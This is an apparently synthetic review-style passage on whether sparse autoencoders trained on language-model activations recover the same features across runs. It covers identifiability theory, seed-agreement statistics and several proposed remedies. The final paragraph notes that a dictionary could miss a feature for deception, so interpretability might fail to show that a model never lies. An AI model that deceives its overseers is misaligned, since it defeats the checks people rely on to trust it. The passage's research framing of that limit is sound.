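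Knowing which weights are zero is more informative than a general preference for zeros. If we know that a subject does not depend on mathematical ability, we can rule out a rotation by 10 degrees, because it would give the subject a non-zero weight on that ability. A general preference for zeros can still leave a tie, as it did between the two descriptions of the three-output model.

Comparing two networks on the same inputs does not identify the axes either. With enough inputs, we can find the rotation between the two representations, but rotating both together leaves every comparison unchanged. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA can find the axes in each network separately, and we can then match them across networks by the shapes of their distributions. In Li's simulations, this matched every variable correctly when the shapes differed, but when the shapes were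 all the same, only 31% of matches were correct, which is about chance.

In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) studies data produced by applying a piecewise linear function, such as a ReLU network, to clusters of latent points. Each cluster is Gaussian, and the cluster labels are not observed. Under suitable conditions, the data determine the latent distribution and the function up to one invertible linear map and a shift. Reducing this ambiguity to the order and scale of the latent variables requires further assumptions, including that the variables are independent within each cluster.

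Independence within clusters helps only if the clusters have different shapes. Clusters with different shapes serve the same purpose as contexts with different variances in Khemakhem and colleagues' identifiable VAE, but don't need labels.

Sparsity can also apply to how the variables influence each other. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun et al., 2025) assumes that each latent variable in a language model depends on only a few others, at the same token or earlier ones. If the influences are also varied enough, the description with the fewest connections recovers the variables up to order and scale. The method models the random disturbances with a Laplace distribution, because Gaussian disturbances would again allow rotations.

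In the example of the patient with inflammation, we would choose the wrong description by counting arrows if there were no disturbances, because replacing "inflammation" with "inflammation minus drug" removes the only arrow between the two variables. Now suppose that independent disturbances affect inflammation and the drug, such as an infection and a missed dose. A missed dose immediately changes "inflammation minus drug", so that description needs two arrows, one from the current drug level and one from the previous level, while the original description still needs only one. Counting arrows now gives the right answer, provided that each disturbance acts on one of the true variables at a time.

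## How stable the features of sparse autoencoders are

If a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, the uniqueness theorems imply that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on the same activations should find the same directions. In practice, they agree on only some directions. The number they share depends on the type of autoencoder and on how researchers count.

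### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts an activation vector x with d entries into a longer code z with m entries, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = b + Dz.

Each entry of z has a row in the encoder matrix W and a column in the decoder matrix D. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and training normally keeps their length at one. The vector b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Researchers usually call an entry of z, together with its row of W and column of D, a feature.

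In an L1 autoencoder, σ is ReLU, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the squared error. BatchTopK, a common variant, keeps the largest entries across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more features than others.

Suppose the dictionary D has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), W is the transpose of D, b is zero and k = 1. For the activation (1, 0.2), the encoder computes 1, 0.2 and 0.85. It keeps only the largest value, 1, so the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the squared error is 0.04.

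### Where practice departs from the theorems

The uniqueness theorems assume exact reconstruction and known values of m and k. Real SAEs leave some of the variance unexplained, often more than 10%, and researchers have to guess m and k.

Learned dictionaries also contain very similar or opposite directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) attribute this partly to the requirement that codes be non-negative. A variable that can be positive or negative then needs two features, with directions d and −d. If the learned directions are exactly opposite, the spark of the dictionary is 2, and the theorems do not apply even to codes with a single active feature.

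The encoder is another weak point, because it is linear apart from σ. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and W is again the transpose of D. The activation (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two directions, but the encoder computes 1, 1 and 1.2 for the three features. With k = 2, it keeps the third feature and drops one of the correct ones. Different encoder weights would fix this example because the three directions are linearly independent, but when there are more directions than dimensions, no linear map can correct for every overlap.

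In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that TopK autoencoders nevertheless come close to meeting the theorems' conditions. They prove that a dictionary D satisfies the spark condition if encoding Da returns a for every k-sparse code a. Training, however, only compares real activations with their reconstructions, and these can match perfectly even if two different codes decode to the same vector.

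### The same activations with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026, first released in January 2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. To compare two runs, they matched features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time.

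By this definition, two runs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them, and two runs on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They also paired features one to one, but used only the decoder columns and averaged the absolute cosines of the pairs. The average was 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others.

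| Study | Model | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Share with matching encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share with matching encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average share of runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.80 |
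| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.81 |

Part of the gap comes from using different measures. If 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have a cosine of 0.45, the mean is 0.80, but only 70% of features pass a threshold of 0.7. Fewer still would pass if the encoder rows also had to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a mean, a share above a threshold, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share, which makes results easier to compare.

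Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as they added features or raised k, and rose with longer training. Their autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as Song and colleagues' did, and Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Training time cannot explain the difference on Pythia, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as much text.

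The studies disagree about which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found L1 autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3% of an L1 autoencoder's features were missing from nearly all other runs, compared with 9.8% for TopK at similar sparsity. However, the L1 autoencoder explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. Their L1 autoencoders had many features that were almost never active, which lowered the average consistency.

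Rare features are generally less consistent than common ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs, the mean cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can keep changing after its reconstruction error stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. The error stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at a mean best cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times what random dictionaries would give.

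Comparisons also need different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to an earlier finding that features match across layers.

### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features in their main TopK experiment were stable and about 10% were unstable. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

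Removing unstable features from the reconstruction harmed next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often, with the term "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

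Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many of these features belong to different bases for the same subspace. To show how this could happen, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. Different runs recovered the 80 other directions almost perfectly. Features for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs still recovered much of the same subspace. The spark of this dictionary is at most 3, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply when two or more features are active.

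In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run occupied a subspace that also captured most of the unstable features of other runs. This is consistent with basis ambiguity but does not establish it as the explanation, because the subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and random directions drawn from the same uneven distribution would also share their main axes. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that basis ambiguity may not account for every unstable feature.

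Combining training runs can make a dictionary more reproducible. In one study, researchers pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

### Stable directions with unstable codes

The comparisons so far concern the dictionary, but interpreters mostly use the codes: they ask which features are active on a given text. Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability for both. An SAE is nearly identifiable if, for any two runs on unlimited data, some signed permutation Π satisfies

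‖z(x) − Πz′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D,

where ε_z and ε_D are small. This is a form of statistical, not structural, identifiability.

They then prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The proof uses a dictionary in which two pairs of directions span the same plane. For example, one pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the sum of the first pair and about 2.24 times the sum of the second, so two encoders with this dictionary can reconstruct it exactly without sharing any active features. The dictionary in the proof is artificial, because all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, and the theorem does not establish how often trained SAEs have this problem.

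A classical condition that prevents it is the restricted isometry property (RIP), which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse vector z. In other words, any small set of directions must be close to perpendicular. For δ below 1, this rules out two different sparse codes for the same activation, as the spark condition does.

Nobody can check this condition for a large dictionary, because with 4,096 features and k = 40 there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets of active features. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that covers only the combinations in the data. It requires the condition to hold for the features active in either of two randomly drawn activations. To measure violations, they add up each direction's squared cosines with the others in such a set, then average these sums over the directions. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 score 0.25,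 and perpendicular ones score zero.

Under their main theorem, two SAEs nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if they meet this condition and reconstruct the activations well, and if the active features occur in enough different combinations and with enough different values. The disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof in Lean after the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues found that the assumption about varied values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

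They made three changes to the TopK autoencoder:

- AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both d and −d.
- The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a penalty on the score for overlapping directions.
- A version called iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoding step with five. Each step adds a learned correction that depends on the features selected in the previous one, which helps with overlaps.

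To compare codes, they paired the features of two runs and divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one:

| Autoencoder | Synthetic data: error | Mean direction cosine | Code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Mean direction cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
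| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, which came from a random dictionary, the full method recovered almost the same features and codes every time. On Pythia, it had the lowest error but the least consistent codes. AbsTopK alone gave the best agreement there, and adding the penalty on overlaps lowered that agreement. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty raised the code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to the optimisation, but another cause may be that real activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 directions.

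With k = 40, a code overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share roughly 23 of the 40 features active on a typical token. This would be hard to infer from the mean direction cosine of 0.81. The codes may differ partly because the dictionaries do, so these figures do not isolate the effect in the theorem. But anyone who reports which features a model "used" on a particular text should check the codes as well as the directions.

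### Ordered and atomic features

Wang and colleagues tried to make dictionaries comparable by giving the features a fixed order. Their ordered SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from only the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on, with the error averaged over all these lengths. The most useful features should therefore come first. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, does this for only a few lengths, so features that fall between two of those lengths can still swap places.

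They state a theorem that this training recovers the true dictionary, ordered by how often each feature is active, provided the spark condition holds. The proof assumes the ordering by frequency, but minimising the loss puts first whichever feature removes the most error. Suppose two perpendicular features are never active together, and one has the value 1 in 60% of examples while the other has the value 10 in the remaining 40%. Training would put the rarer feature first. The theorem needs another assumption, such as that activations are of similar size.

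In a synthetic test with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On Gemma-2 2B, different runs of the ordered SAE agreed better than runs of Matryoshka SAEs on the order of the directions and on roughly the first thousand directions, but worse on the dictionary as a whole.

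*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes a stronger assumption, that each representation is exactly a sparse, non-negative sum of fixed "atoms" whose directions satisfy a condition similar to the RIP. If the atoms occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

Their second theorem concerns SAEs with too few features to represent all the atoms. Such an SAE still recovers the most common atoms if it has a suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal loss. With m features, it is then guaranteed to recover any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m-th most common. This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², where i is an atom's rank, an SAE with 10,000 features is guaranteed to recover only on the order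 of 100 atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

The theory predicts that features of small SAEs will persist in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different datasets will share the features common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. Across pairs of datasets, SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the directions found by principal component analysis overlapped by at most 15%.

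This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less across runs, because a larger dictionary can keep the common features and add many rare ones that differ each time. But the tests do not show whether the shared features belong to the model or to the text. Peng and colleagues also have not yet tested the theory on residual streams.

### Feature splitting and absorption

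A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In a related problem called absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a separate feature for that word does.

Sparsity itself can lead a dictionary to learn directions that differ from the model's. Suppose a model has separate directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and "pet" is present whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with these three directions needs two active features to reconstruct a text about a dog. A dictionary with the combined directions "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" reconstructs it equally well with one, so it scores better on a sparsity objective. The uniqueness theorems do not rule this out, because they require examples of many combinations, including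 dogs that are not pets.

Peng and colleagues found that a feature can disappear as an SAE gets larger, then return at a still larger size. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, which began with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the broad feature still responded to all the "ah" words but to only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups, which now had their own features. With 131,072 features, a feature for the letter "a" again responded to at least 93% of each group. This drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. The feature therefore went missing because of the SAE's settings, not because the model changed.

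Absorption probably does not explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their autoencoders, although the standard test was not designed for MLP outputs.

### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features are easy to describe. In the usual test, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then uses that description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights. The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for larger models. When they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

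Words and topics are sparse, since each appears in only a few texts. A random network may preserve this pattern, so an SAE can find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. However, Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

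Agreement between runs was a better test in this case. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that most of the stable features disappeared, even though the feature descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly. On activations from a trained model, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

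They also created activations from 3,200 known features with realistic differences in frequency. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the true features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

### What agreement between runs can establish

Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a model's true variables. If two runs each find a direction close to the true one, those directions must be close to each other. For example, if both have a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, their cosine with each other is at least 0.80. So if the two directions differ completely, at least one of them is wrong.

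This applies to individual features, not whole dictionaries. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true ones. The features that best matched the true directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but the mean cosine similarity between runs was only 0.77. The extra features could differ between runs without affecting the recovered ones.

Runs can also agree on the wrong directions because they share data, architecture and loss. For example, every run could learn the combined directions "pet + dog" and "pet + cat". Principal component analysis gives the same result each time (unless components have equal variance), but this does not make the components the model's own variables. Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs tracked the recovery of true features in their simulations, but they knew that a sparse dictionary had produced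 that data, and nobody knows whether one produces a language model's activations.

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose call SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Barez and colleagues recommend presenting them as one valid approximation among several. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, we can verify this from its answers, even if another run would not find that direction. Barez and colleagues suggest further checks, such as whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses and whether its effects match the concept. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if it is stable, because researchers can then reuse their descriptions and compare results.

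Uniqueness matters more when someone treats the dictionary as a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers had hoped to use such a list to verify, for instance, that a model would never lie. One of Paulo and Belrose's runs had a clearly described feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A dictionary could miss a feature for deception in the same way, so failing to find one does not mean that the model has no such variable.
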